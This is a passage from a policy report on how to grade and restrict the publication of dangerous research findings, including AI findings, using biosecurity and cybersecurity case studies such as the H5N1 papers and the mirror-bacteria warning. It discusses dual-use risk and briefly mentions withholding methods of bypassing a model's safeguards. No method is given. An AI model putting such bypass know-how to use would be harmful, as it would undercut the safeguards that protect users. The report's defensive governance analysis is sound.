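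A publisher could still use the figures to grade magnitude, with harms below 50 deaths or $1 billion in the lowest class and harms of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in the highest. Outsiders could then check whether a harm was "very high-magnitude", although the publisher would also have to consider defences, uplift and the number of possible attackers.

### Two findings with the same worst case

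Suppose two research teams study how AI models might help criminals disrupt a country's food supply. One finds a weakness in the online system that supermarkets use to order stock. The other finds a weakness in the controllers of shop freezers. Both estimate that the worst credible attack would cost $3 billion.

| Factor | Ordering system | Freezers |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | $3 billion | $3 billion |
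| Defence | One company can repair the system in two weeks | Shop owners must replace a part by hand, which will take about four years |
| Reversibility | Backups can restore the orders | Thawed food is lost |
| Already public | Most of the method | Only a general concern |
| Marginal uplift | Saves an expert a few days | Gives a beginner a complete plan |
| Possible attackers | A few skilled groups | Thousands of people with basic computing skills |
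| Chance of misuse within five years if withheld | 2% | 1% |
| Chance of misuse within five years if published now | 2.5% | 16% |
| Added expected harm | $15 million | $450 million |

Publishing the freezer finding would add 30 times as much expected harm as publishing the ordering system finding. The percentages are guesses, as they often would be in practice, but they don't have to be exact for the ranking to hold. If the first team had underestimated the effect of publication tenfold, the added harm for the ordering system would be $150 million, still a third of the figure for the freezers.

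The first team could tell the company, wait two weeks for the repair and then publish its methods. The second team needs to warn shop owners, who won't replace a part without a reason. But it could give the methods only to the manufacturers and the relevant government agency until most of the freezers are safe. The team would have to accept some attention hazard from the public warning.

The harm thresholds would not separate these cases, because both exceed $1 billion and fall far short of hundreds of billions. The Meselson Center's likelihood bands would not separate them either, since 2.5% and 16% would both score 1. Only the consequence scores or the written answers could show the difference.

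### Where the estimates are weakest

There is very little data on rare catastrophes. If researchers had published 300 comparable papers and no disaster had followed, the record would still be statistically compatible with a risk of about 1% per paper. For a finding that could kill a million people, a 1% risk would mean 10,000 expected deaths. Even this calculation assumes that the papers were comparable and that any misuse would have happened by now.

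Known attempts at bioterrorism are hard to interpret too. Atanda and colleagues say that al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, began an anthrax programme after reading Western biomedical publications, and that the group set up a basic laboratory but never carried out the planned attack. Lewis and colleagues instead point to American worry about bioterrorism as what prompted the programme. Both may be true, but they suggest different precautions. Publishers should restrict methods if the papers mattered most, but that would not have been enough if the public worry did.

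Assessors may also disagree widely, as reviewers did over a study of AI-designed toxins. Atanda and colleagues tested their questions in a tabletop exercise and on RAND projects, but do not report how closely different people's scores agreed. Coarse scores can hide such disagreements. If one assessor puts the chance of misuse at 0.01% and another at 1%, both give a score of 1. But for an attack that would kill 10,000 people, the first expects one death and the second expects 100. It would be better if assessors wrote down their probabilities separately before any discussion and the publisher kept the whole range instead of an average.

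Researchers also have an interest in the outcome. Under the Meselson Center's procedure, they make the first assessment of their own work, and answering "no" to the first question saves them time and makes publication easier. The Center's leaders must agree with that answer, which helps, but they too may want the Center to publish.

The hardest problem is that the decisive facts may be secret. An intelligence agency might know that a hostile group already has the method, in which case publication would add little, or that the group lacks exactly the step the paper describes. In the extreme case of nuclear weapons, OpenAI acknowledges that their development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". Without those facts, a company or university can score a finding carefully and still misjudge its severity by a large factor.

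Asking the government may help. But one expert whom Atanda and colleagues consulted warned that information is very hard to control once the government has it, even when officials share it only with those who need to know. Researchers could start with a general question, such as whether officials know of a defence against a certain kind of attack, and share the method only if the answer makes that necessary.

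## Why restrict the most severe findings, and when does the argument fail?

Even when assessors agree that a finding is extremely severe, they still need a reason to keep it from the public. The usual argument for restriction has three premises:

1. Nobody can take back a publication, but a publisher can release a withheld finding later.
2. One misuse of a very severe finding could do more harm than many publications do good.
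3. When many people hold a finding and any of them can release it, the least cautious person decides for everyone.

If all three premises hold, people with a very dangerous finding should withhold its most useful details by default and decide together when to release them. The premises are mostly sound, but the conclusion doesn't always follow. Secrecy protects people only while attackers can't get the information another way, and it can leave defenders unprepared.

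### Weighing a detail's benefit against its harm

In the simplest model, a detail is worth releasing if its benefit exceeds the expected harm it adds, which is the added probability of misuse times the size of the harm.

Suppose that publishing a method would bring $5 million of scientific benefit and raise the chance of misuse by 0.1 percentage points. If one misuse would cost $1 billion, the added expected harm is $1 million, so the method is worth publishing. If one misuse would cost $100 billion, the added expected harm is $100 million, 20 times the benefit. The headline result might still be worth publishing without the method. If it brought $4 million of benefit and raised the chance of misuse by only 0.001 percentage points, the added expected harm would be $1 million.

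An obvious objection is that this rule could justify suppressing almost anything. A one-in-a-million rise in the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe also has an expected cost of $100 million, and a nervous assessor can always imagine such a catastrophe. But the same arithmetic applies to prevention. If publication also helped defenders and lowered the chance of that catastrophe by two in a million, this would be worth $200 million. The model therefore needs another term:

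*ordinary benefit + (probability removed by helping defenders × magnitude) > probability added by helping attackers × magnitude*

When the potential harm is very large, the ordinary benefit of publishing hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether the detail helps attackers or defenders more. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe make a similar point in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, arguing that greater potential harm increases both the good and bad effects of disclosure on security. Severity therefore makes a wrong decision more harmful, but doesn't determine whether publishing or withholding would be the mistake.

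### How long would secrecy last?

Attackers may discover a withheld finding for themselves. If such rediscoveries happen at random, at an average rate of *r* per year, and defenders need *T* years to fix the problem, the chance that attackers find it before the fix is:

*1 − exp(−rT)*

Here, exp(−rT) is the chance that no attacker finds it in that time. Two invented flaws, with illustrative numbers, show how much the result can vary. One is in the software of a single signalling centre, and the other is in a part that thousands of locomotives share. Either flaw could stop a country's trains for a week, so they are equally severe.

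| | Signalling software | Locomotive part |
|---|---|---|
| Rediscoveries by attackers per year (*r*) | 0.1 | 2 |
| Years needed for the fix (*T*) | 0.25 | 3 |
| Chance that attackers find it before the fix | About 2.5% | About 99.8% |
| Average time attackers have it before the fix, if the finder publishes at once | 3 months | 36 months |
| Average time attackers have it before the fix, if the finder keeps it secret | About 1 day | About 30 months |

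Secrecy protects the signalling centre for almost the whole repair period, but the locomotives for only about six months. If the danger grows the longer attackers know about an unrepaired flaw, publishing the locomotive flaw would make the railways safer if the publicity got the parts replaced in less than 30 months. Publishing the signalling flaw would help only if the operator could finish the repair in about a day.

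The locomotive case also weakens the first premise. A publisher can release a withheld finding later, but the owners can't get back the months in which they didn't know to replace the part. If an attack happens during those months, the damage may be as irreversible as publishing the finding.

The rediscovery rate is usually the least reliable number in the calculation. Researchers have measured it for some software flaws, but for most other findings it is a guess. It should count only discoveries by people who would misuse the finding or pass it to someone who would. If nine in ten people who rediscovered the locomotive flaw were honest and discreet, *r* would fall from 2 to 0.2, the chance of rediscovery by attackers within three years would fall to about 45%, and secrecy would gain about 27 months instead of six. The rate can also rise suddenly when better tools make discoveries easier,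 and in 2026 two AI developers separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

Publishers sometimes argue that restraint is pointless because another group will soon release the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this as a basis for individual decisions, because every group could use it to excuse itself. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This approach works better when a field can coordinate. If one laboratory withholds a result that ten others publish, it loses the benefits of publication without protecting anyone.

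### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

According to Shevlane and Dafoe, attackers gain most from a publication if they couldn't have made the discovery themselves but are skilled enough to use it. They call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". The most capable attackers gain little because they would have found the result anyway, and the least capable can't apply it.

Different parts of a publication help different people. A scientific insight helps capable groups that would otherwise have narrowly missed it. Code helps less skilled people, since experts could write their own from the paper, and a trained AI model helps people who can't afford to train one. Withholding code while publishing the idea therefore does little to stop a well-funded state. AI assistance may increase the number of beginners who can apply a paper, and reduce the number of experts who need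 it by helping them rediscover the result.

How much publication helps defenders depends mainly on whether they already knew of the problem, whether a good fix exists, and how easily the fix can reach everyone who needs it. For software flaws, all three factors often favor publication. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers are also fairly likely to find a software flaw without help. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think publishing software flaws is often good for security, at least once the maker has had time to prepare a patch.

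Biology can be much less favourable to defenders. There is still no vaccine against HIV, so a paper on how to make a similarly difficult virus would give attackers a method without giving defenders a vaccine. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge helps someone make a bomb but doesn't help anyone shelter from one.

These differences are between typical cases, and a particular finding can be an exception. In 2003, a computer security researcher showed that someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key. There was no cheap and complete remedy, because building owners around the world would have had to change their locks by hand. Locksmiths accused the researcher of being irresponsible. A biological finding, on the other hand, can favour defence if it shows that an existing drug works against a new disease. Whatever the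 field, assessors should therefore consider what fix is available and who would have to apply it.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively put AI research closer to biology than to software, because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. In one fraud, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the phone. People can't easily stop recognising each other by voice, and software that detected artificial speech might need to monitor private calls. Detection can also fail. When the creators of Grover, a model that writes fake news, used a detector to filter Grover's articles, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

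In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the full GPT-2 model. Two master's students at Brown University built and released a copy to show that an attacker could easily do the same. Their success is good evidence that the delay could not stop everyone with similar skills. It is weaker evidence that restriction is futile, because rebuilding a system from a published description is much easier than having the original idea, and many would-be misusers had less skill and computing power than the students.

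Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge limits to their framework. They weigh only security, so research that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth publishing for its other benefits. Their judgement about AI also rests on argument and examples, and they did not measure how often publications had helped each side.

### When anyone can publish

The third premise is the unilateralist's curse, from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). Suppose several laboratories have made the same dangerous discovery, and each will publish only if it thinks publication would do more good than harm. Some will be too optimistic and others too pessimistic, but one optimist is enough to make the discovery public. This resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win and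 overpay.

In their model, each laboratory's estimate is the true value of publication plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single laboratory has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that publication is worthwhile. For *N* laboratories, each with this chance *p* of error, the chance that at least one publishes is:

*1 − (1 − p)^N*

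That is about 50% for four laboratories and 82% for ten. None of them has to be selfish or biased for this to happen.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, faced such a decision in 1939, when he realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction. He decided to tell nobody. After the war began, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and told colleagues about the idea, which started Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak, but other scientists were doing similar experiments, and any of them could have made the same choice.

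The model assumes that the laboratories' errors are independent. If the laboratories have all read the same papers and consulted the same experts, they will tend to make the same mistake. The formula therefore probably overstates the effect of adding laboratories in a small, close-knit research field.

Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. The laboratories can share their evidence and reasoning, although sharing a dangerous finding may itself cause harm, or they can hold a majority vote. Each laboratory can also require a higher estimated benefit before it publishes. If the true value of publishing is equally likely to be positive or negative, and is typically about as large as the errors in the laboratories' estimates, the best threshold rises from zero for one laboratory to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. A laboratory that can't safely contact the others can consider how a vote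 among them would probably go.

This advice could silence people who are right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, complains that people often invoke the curse to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may be more memorable than the ones who did harm, and that a vote could include outsiders as well as the people able to act. Including outsiders works in Ellsberg's case, but they can't easily judge a dangerous method that they mustn't see. Perhaps the nearest substitute is a panel of outsiders who promise to keep the method secret.

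The curse also applies in reverse when any one of five reviewers can block a paper. If the true value of publication is +1, the same calculation gives a 58% chance that at least one reviewer will wrongly block it. The Frontier Model Forum's rule of restricting information when experts disagree has some of this bias toward blocking. Reviewers can at least reconsider a refusal, so the bias is easier to defend for a very severe finding than for a routine one. A majority vote with a fixed date for review would reduce both wrongful publication and wrongful blocking.

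### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists publicly described a threat they judged extremely severe. The main molecules of life have a left- or right-handed form, and all known organisms use the same forms. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would consist of the opposite ones. *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues) warned that it might evade many immune defences and natural predators. The scientists could not rule out deadly infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, and they thought no countermeasure could reverse its spread through the world's ecosystems.

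If severity alone decided the matter, the group should have kept quiet. Instead, it published an article in *Science* and a 299-page technical report, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025). The group explained in the report that it did not think publicity was always the best response to a threat, but considered it necessary here for two reasons.

One reason for a public warning was that well-meaning scientists were the people most likely to create mirror bacteria. McCarty and Moorhouse recount in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* that several such scientists had hoped to do so, and that the US National Science Foundation had awarded a $3 million grant in 2019 for work on mirror cells. A private warning could not have reached every laboratory that might take up the idea. Lewis and colleagues explain that the Australian government had reasoned similarly about the mousepox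 paper, because another group might have made the same change to a contagious virus without expecting the result.

Publicity quickly deals with this kind of danger, because a well-meaning scientist who believes the warning has no reason to continue. Kate Adamala and John Glass wrote in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they had been excited about making mirror life until they learned of the risk. James Smith, who co-wrote the article, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that everyone who had said they wanted to make mirror life had joined the discussion and now opposed it.

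The group's other reason was that prevention needs many people to cooperate. Adamala and colleagues want funders to refuse to support creating mirror bacteria, governments to prevent certain precursors from being produced, and officials to consider monitoring purchases of some materials. None of these people could act on a secret warning. Scientists would also give up little by taking these precautions, because other methods can provide most of the benefits they expect from mirror bacteria.

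Attackers, meanwhile, could do little with the information in the near term. Adamala and colleagues thought the capability was probably at least a decade away and would need large investments. Smith said most synthetic biologists in the field expected it to take 10 to 30 years, and that people put the cost at $500 million to $1 billion. But he warned that these forecasts might not account for AI speeding up progress, and said some scientists, such as the geneticist George Church, thought it might happen within a couple of years.

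The basic idea was already public before the 2024 warning about mirror life. In 1992, two chemists, James Brewster and Michael Laskowski, pointed out that escaped mirror life would have a built-in immunity to attack from normal life. *Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025), a talk to a US National Academies workshop, also cited a 2010 *WIRED* article that mentioned mirror life's lack of predators. The 2024 warning therefore created only a small idea hazard, but it created a larger attention hazard. Earlier writers had mentioned the danger in passing, whereas Smith now calls it the worst biological threat he has seen described.

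The group held back less than one might expect. It restricted the timing and the audience by working on the analysis in private during 2024 and marking a manuscript of the article as confidential. The published article outlines possible routes to a mirror bacterium and mentions no withheld findings. On the ladder of detail, the group published the concern, the domain, the main findings and much of the pathway from a release to widespread harm. It had no recipe for making the organism to withhold, because no working method existed.

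A warning without the supporting detail would probably have failed to persuade people. Most of the authors were sceptical at first, and Smith said that almost everyone is when they first hear of the idea. The detail also let outsiders examine the argument. One of them, who had doubted that mirror life could cause a global catastrophe, found the technical report "tremendously helpful" in filling in how it might (*Moderately Skeptical of Risks of Mirror Biology*). Critics needed the detail because the analysis is uncertain. McCarty and Moorhouse note that the words "may" and "possible" appear in the report hundreds of times.

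The main harm from publication may come later. Smith now worries most about malicious people who might want to make mirror bacteria in the long term, and the analysis will still be public if the work becomes cheap. The warning has at least started the intended discussion, though that is still far from reliably preventing anyone from making mirror bacteria. The National Academies held their workshop in September 2025, and the World Health Organization's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reports that some scientists treat one precursor as a red line.

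This case is a good reason to reject a rule that the most serious threats always require silence, but it is much weaker evidence for publishing methods. If someone had already found a cheap way to make mirror bacteria, the same scientists could have published the warning and kept the method secret, and their two reasons for publicity would have been just as strong.

### Do warnings attract attackers?

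The best-known evidence for attention hazards is a memo in which al-Qaeda reportedly attributes its interest in biological weapons to Western warnings. The scholarly support for this is thin. Lewis and colleagues give the episode half a sentence and cite Lawrence Wright's 2002 *New Yorker* profile of Ayman al-Zawahiri, a work of journalism, rather than the memo itself.

If the memo is genuine and candid, it shows that public worry can give a hostile group an idea. It doesn't show how much difference the worry made, because al-Zawahiri's reading of Western biomedical publications might have led the group to biological weapons anyway. He may also have emphasised the enemy's fear to win his colleagues' support for the project.

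The historical cases are also a biased sample. Historians are more likely to learn about groups that heard a warning, acted on it and left documents than about groups that ignored a warning or quickly gave up. Attacks that a warning prevented may leave no record at all. The al-Qaeda case and Japan's reaction to the Geneva protocols are therefore evidence that attention hazards exist, but we can infer very little from them about how often warnings backfire.

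Even a warning that attracts attackers can be worthwhile. If the Geneva protocols did encourage Japan, few people would conclude that states should not have renounced biological weapons in public. Suppose a warning makes an attack 10% more likely but leads hospitals to prepare well enough to halve the deaths. The expected number of deaths then falls by 45%. But if hospitals can do nothing with the warning, expected deaths rise by 10%.

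Publishers can reduce the hazard by how they describe a threat. If the obstacles are real, describing them may discourage people looking for an easy weapon. Announcing that experts fear one method above all others encourages them. Adamala and colleagues did some of each. They explained that making a mirror bacterium would be far more complex than any previous feat of biological engineering, but they also called its risks "unprecedented".

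## What has biology learned from restricting research results?

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had no working method to withhold, but two teams of influenza researchers did in 2011. The US government asked those teams to publish their results without the methods.

### The bird flu papers

H5N1 influenza, or bird flu, rarely passes between people but is often fatal. By February 2013 it had killed 364 of the 615 people known to have caught it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which they used as a model for people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams but did not know that the results were dual-use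 until the teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

In October 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of experts that advises the US government, reviewed both papers and decided that publishing them in full would do more harm than good. It wanted the journals to print the general conclusions (the headline result on the ladder of detail) but leave out the methods and the genetic changes, which would go only to people who needed them.

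The Department of Health and Human Services passed this request on, but it had no power over the journals, which delayed publication voluntarily. Many leading influenza researchers also suspended similar experiments.

Supporters of full publication argued that health officials could look for the same genetic changes in wild viruses and get early warning of a pandemic. Sceptics replied that existing surveillance was too weak for this, and that officials who looked for particular changes might miss others with the same effect. If the sceptics were right, the public would have lost little from the redaction, as long as the few laboratories able to use the details could still get them.

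The board reversed its advice in April 2012, after reviewing revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full and by 12 votes to 6 to publish a further revision of Fouchier's. Some of the new evidence may have lowered the board's estimate of how severe the harm could be. For example, Kawaoka's altered virus had not killed the ferrets, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. But the board also relied on unpublished data about the disease and a classified briefing, and it did not explain how much weight it gave each consideration. Outsiders therefore couldn't properly check either the reversal or the six dissenting votes.

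Redaction would have come late anyway. Lewis and colleagues recount that Fouchier had already presented his work at a conference in Malta in September 2011, a month before the board's first review.

### Why nobody could share the missing details

The board's original advice depended on a secure way to send the methods to researchers and health officials around the world. The health department looked into this but judged it infeasible for these two papers. An organisation would have had to store the details, decide who qualified to see them and punish recipients who passed them on, and none was ready to do this.

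*Nature*'s editors decided in 2012 not to redact key findings or send them only to selected readers. Philip Campbell of *Nature* later defended this decision at a meeting described in the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017). He asked how information could stay confidential once it reached a university or public health laboratory, and warned that redaction would prevent other scientists from checking the work. *Science*'s editors instead supported an international system for sharing restricted details.

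Withholding the results also created a diplomatic problem. Under an international agreement, countries that supply influenza virus samples share in the benefits of the research. A group of experts at the World Health Organization feared that some countries would see secrecy as a breach of this agreement and send fewer samples. In February 2012, the group recommended full publication, two months before the American board changed its mind.

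Export control laws made things harder because they restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technical information to foreigners. The Dutch government tried to apply its own to Fouchier's work. American law exempts "fundamental research" that scientists ordinarily publish, but research can lose this exemption if the government requires a security review before publication. A laboratory may then need a licence even to show the results to a foreign colleague in the same building.

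Two lawyers, Kimberly Strosnider and Doron Hindin, told the National Academies that stricter export controls could backfire. Researchers might skip a voluntary security review and publish, because most unclassified results fall outside the controls once they are public. Export controls also don't stop one American from giving the information to another inside the United States.

Public-records law can force a government to release information it wants to restrict. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency can refuse only if an exemption applies. Calling unclassified information "sensitive" doesn't create an exemption. To keep the withheld methods secure, the US government might have had to classify them, which would have shut out many of the foreign scientists who were supposed to receive them.

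*Nature* and *Science* both eventually published the methods, so we cannot learn from the dispute whether redaction prevents misuse. It does show that officials could not set up a way to share a dangerous paper with only selected readers in the six months between the board's two reviews.

### The botulinum toxin report

In 2013, researchers at California's health department reported what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin, which existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralise. They asked to publish without the toxin's genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no treatment was known. This restriction was much simpler than the one proposed for the influenza papers, because the researchers chose it, it covered only the sequence, and the reason for it would no longer apply if a treatment was found.

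The reason for withholding the sequence no longer applied once other laboratories received and tested strains of the bacterium and found that existing antitoxins worked after all. With the danger much reduced, the sequence could be published.

This restriction ended when it was no longer needed, but the case also shows how secrecy can prolong a mistake. Lewis and colleagues point out that withholding the sequence severely limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. It also made it harder to check the original claim, which was the whole justification for secrecy. The researchers who withheld the sequence could have reduced both problems by giving it to a few independent laboratories from the start.

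### How US policy graded research

Journals have seldom restricted papers because of the risk of misuse. The advisory board reviewed only six manuscripts between 2005 and 2012, according to the National Academies. Campbell said that *Nature* had sought a technical assessment of six papers in 2015 and 2016 and rejected none because of the risk. Dangerous results may be rare, or editors may fail to recognise them.

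Publication is also a late point to intervene, because colleagues may already have heard the results and the researchers' careers depend on the paper. After the influenza dispute, US policy therefore focused on identifying risky projects earlier.

| Policy | Research covered | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Federally funded work that used one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins in one of seven types of experiment | Funding agencies had to assess the risk and agree a plan to reduce it |
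| 2014 | The same combination of pathogens and experiments | Universities and other institutions had to review the work too |
| 2024 | Dual-use research of concern, and research involving pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | More studies needed special review |
| 2026 | Work with any biological agent that could lead to one of seven dangerous outcomes and serious harm to society | No federal money for dangerous work, and independent review of borderline projects |

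Under the 2012 rules, a plan could specify how and when researchers would communicate their results. If that was not enough, an agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work or stop funding it. The rules affected few projects. NIH found 785 that used a listed pathogen or toxin, but judged only ten to be dual-use research of concern. Seven of the ten involved influenza.

A list is easy to apply, but several experts told the National Academies that this one covered some harmless work on listed pathogens and left out dangerous work on unlisted ones. Mousepox was not on the list, so the rules might not have covered the 2001 experiment that had caused so much concern.

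The 2024 policy covered two categories of research. The first was dual-use research of concern, which is work that could easily be misapplied, and the Meselson Center's framework follows the same definition. The second involved pathogens likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause at least moderate disease. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter rules, gave the policy an A minus in an article by Zimmer and Mueller (2024). His main complaint was that the government would not give the public detailed information about the risky research it evaluated.

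In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful. The order also called for the 2024 policy to be replaced within 120 days. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadline had passed without a replacement. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order.

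The new policy covers research based on its possible consequences rather than on a list of pathogens. Researchers must decide whether their work could have one of the seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. If experts would expect such an outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", the project must go to a new independent review body before it can receive federal money. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years.

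The US government put far fewer requirements on publication. If a journal asks, authors must describe the precautions they took, and journals "could consider" reviewing risky papers more strictly. Purely computational research is mostly exempt, even when it designs new biological agents, but the rules apply once someone proposes to make one of those agents.

The transition is incomplete. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps suspended projects on hold until the agency issues detailed requirements. One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue their guidance, a deadline that passed in mid-November 2026, while another gives them 180 days, until mid-January 2027.

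Many biologists fear that the policy will discourage useful work. ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, objected that the policy's broad categories could weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Even Lipsitch thought that officials could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

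The projects already on hold partly support these fears. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects were suspended in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. The old list could miss a dangerous experiment on an unlisted pathogen, but a broad definition lets cautious officials and universities stop far safer work.

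### Grading the data and tools behind biological AI

Two proposals from early 2026 apply grades to AI itself, one to the data that developers use to train biological models and the other to the finished models.

Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4, in *Science* in February 2026. They are modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling pathogens. A dataset's level depends on how much it could help an AI model gain worrying abilities, and each level adds controls to those of the levels below it. Most biological data would stay open. The restrictions would apply mainly to new data on viruses, especially data that link a virus's genes to how easily it spreads, how ill it makes people or how well it evades immunity.

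*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a post by an academic at the University of Virginia, summarises the evidence for this approach. Two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did substantially worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left viral data out of the training. But someone with enough skill could train a model further on viral data that are already public. The levels would therefore mainly prevent misuse of data that nobody has released yet, which is a good reason to concentrate on new data.

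Scientists already accept similar controls for medical records. OpenSAFELY, a British system, lets researchers analyse patients' records without giving them copies. Such controls would be harder to use in an epidemic, because laboratories everywhere might need new data on a virus within days.

The framework for finished models, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation. It sorts models into four risk levels and distinguishes two ways of providing them. A developer can give users the full model, including its code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training), or keep the model on its own computers and let people send requests through an online interface.

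| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: low | A general model of proteins or genomes, untested in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3: medium | Redesigns a virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
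| 4: high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

Online access lowers the required check by one step at every level except the lowest. The developer can watch for unusual requests, keep its safeguards in place and cut off a user, but can't do any of this once someone has downloaded the model. Online access can also help more people, because they don't need powerful computers or the expertise to run the model themselves.

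At the simplest level, the developer would check a user's email address or phone number and their link to a relevant institution. To confirm that the user has a good reason for access, it might hold a video call or inspect an identity document, and look for publications or other signs that the person works in science. For a specific project, it would also check the funding or ask a colleague at the same institution. The plan for the influenza papers failed partly over the question of who should qualify, which these checks answer.

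Carter and Butchello suggest licences that forbid users to pass on models at the two highest risk levels, but a licence can only deter leaks, not prevent them. They also accept that the risk levels are a starting point, because there is no established way to measure how useful a biological model would be to an attacker.

Interviewees worried that legitimacy checks would favour rich, well-known universities over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Several wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person to decide instead of an automatic check. That would be fairer but more expensive, and small research groups may struggle to keep even a simple registration system running when staff leave.

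The Virginia academic argues that scientists have little career incentive to restrict access to their models. University promotion committees have only recently begun to reward scientists for releasing free software and open models, and most would give little credit for a model with restricted access. A young researcher who restricted access would have to pay for hosting and checks, and might get less recognition than a rival who put everything online.

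### Which lessons apply to AI findings?

The clearest lesson is to arrange restricted access before anyone needs it. The American board asked for a secure channel only after two papers were ready to print and one author had spoken publicly about his work. Before running a dangerous-capability evaluation, an AI developer can decide who will hold the sensitive results and who may see them, and can sign agreements with outside experts. The trusted networks in the Frontier Model Forum's tiers could provide this restricted access if they include enough people outside the companies.

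A restriction also needs a stated reason that someone other than the author can test. For example, a developer that withholds a method of bypassing its model's safeguards could promise to publish it once the weakness is fixed, and let an independent evaluator confirm that the fix works. Without such a test, the developer might keep the method secret for years after the danger has passed, or publish it after a fix that doesn't work.

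A restricted paper stays secret only if its readers don't share it. AI researchers have an advantage over the influenza teams because they can let people use software and data without giving them copies. For example, a developer could keep a set of hazardous test questions on its own server, let outsiders submit their models, and return only the scores. Outsiders would also need some way to check the quality of the questions, but far fewer people would have to see them.

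Biology's experience is a poor guide to how much openness is safe in AI research, because biological hazards usually depend on laboratories and materials. The Congressional Research Service noted that even someone with the full influenza methods would have needed more knowledge and skill to make the virus. Participants at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) thought that computational work typically poses little risk until someone combines it with other tools and takes it into a laboratory.

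The need for physical materials also gives defenders a chance to stop an attack. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders, although NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the latest American rules leave a gap outside federally funded science. These barriers still make it harder to misuse an AI finding about biological weapons. They may not limit a finding that helps someone break into computers, because the attacker might need only a laptop and an internet connection. The case for withholding working code is therefore stronger than the influenza dispute alone would suggest. But software flaws are usually quicker to repair than biological weaknesses, so the code may not need to stay secret as long.

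The US government enforces its rules for biology mainly by threatening to withdraw federal research money, which gives it little power over private companies. This was already a gap in biology. The same threat would have much less effect on the largest AI developers, because they pay for most of their own research. A government that wanted them to follow a graded scheme would probably need legislation, contracts or the companies' agreement.

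## What do cybersecurity's severity scores and deadlines teach?

Computer security specialists have far more practice than biologists at publishing dangerous findings. Most of these findings are vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker make software do something its owner never intended. The software's maker can usually fix such a flaw with a patch, so specialists mainly argue about how many days the maker should get before the public hears of it.

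### Deadlines for repairing a flaw

Under coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells those who can fix it before making it public. They may do nothing while the flaw stays secret. A deadline for publication gives them a reason to act, because their customers will learn of the flaw whether or not a patch exists.

CERT/CC (2000), an American centre that handles reports of software flaws, announced that it would publish each flaw 45 days after it was first reported, even without a patch. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still has this rule, but allows earlier or later publication if attackers are already using the flaw, if the threat is especially serious or trivial, or if fixing the flaw requires changing a technical standard.

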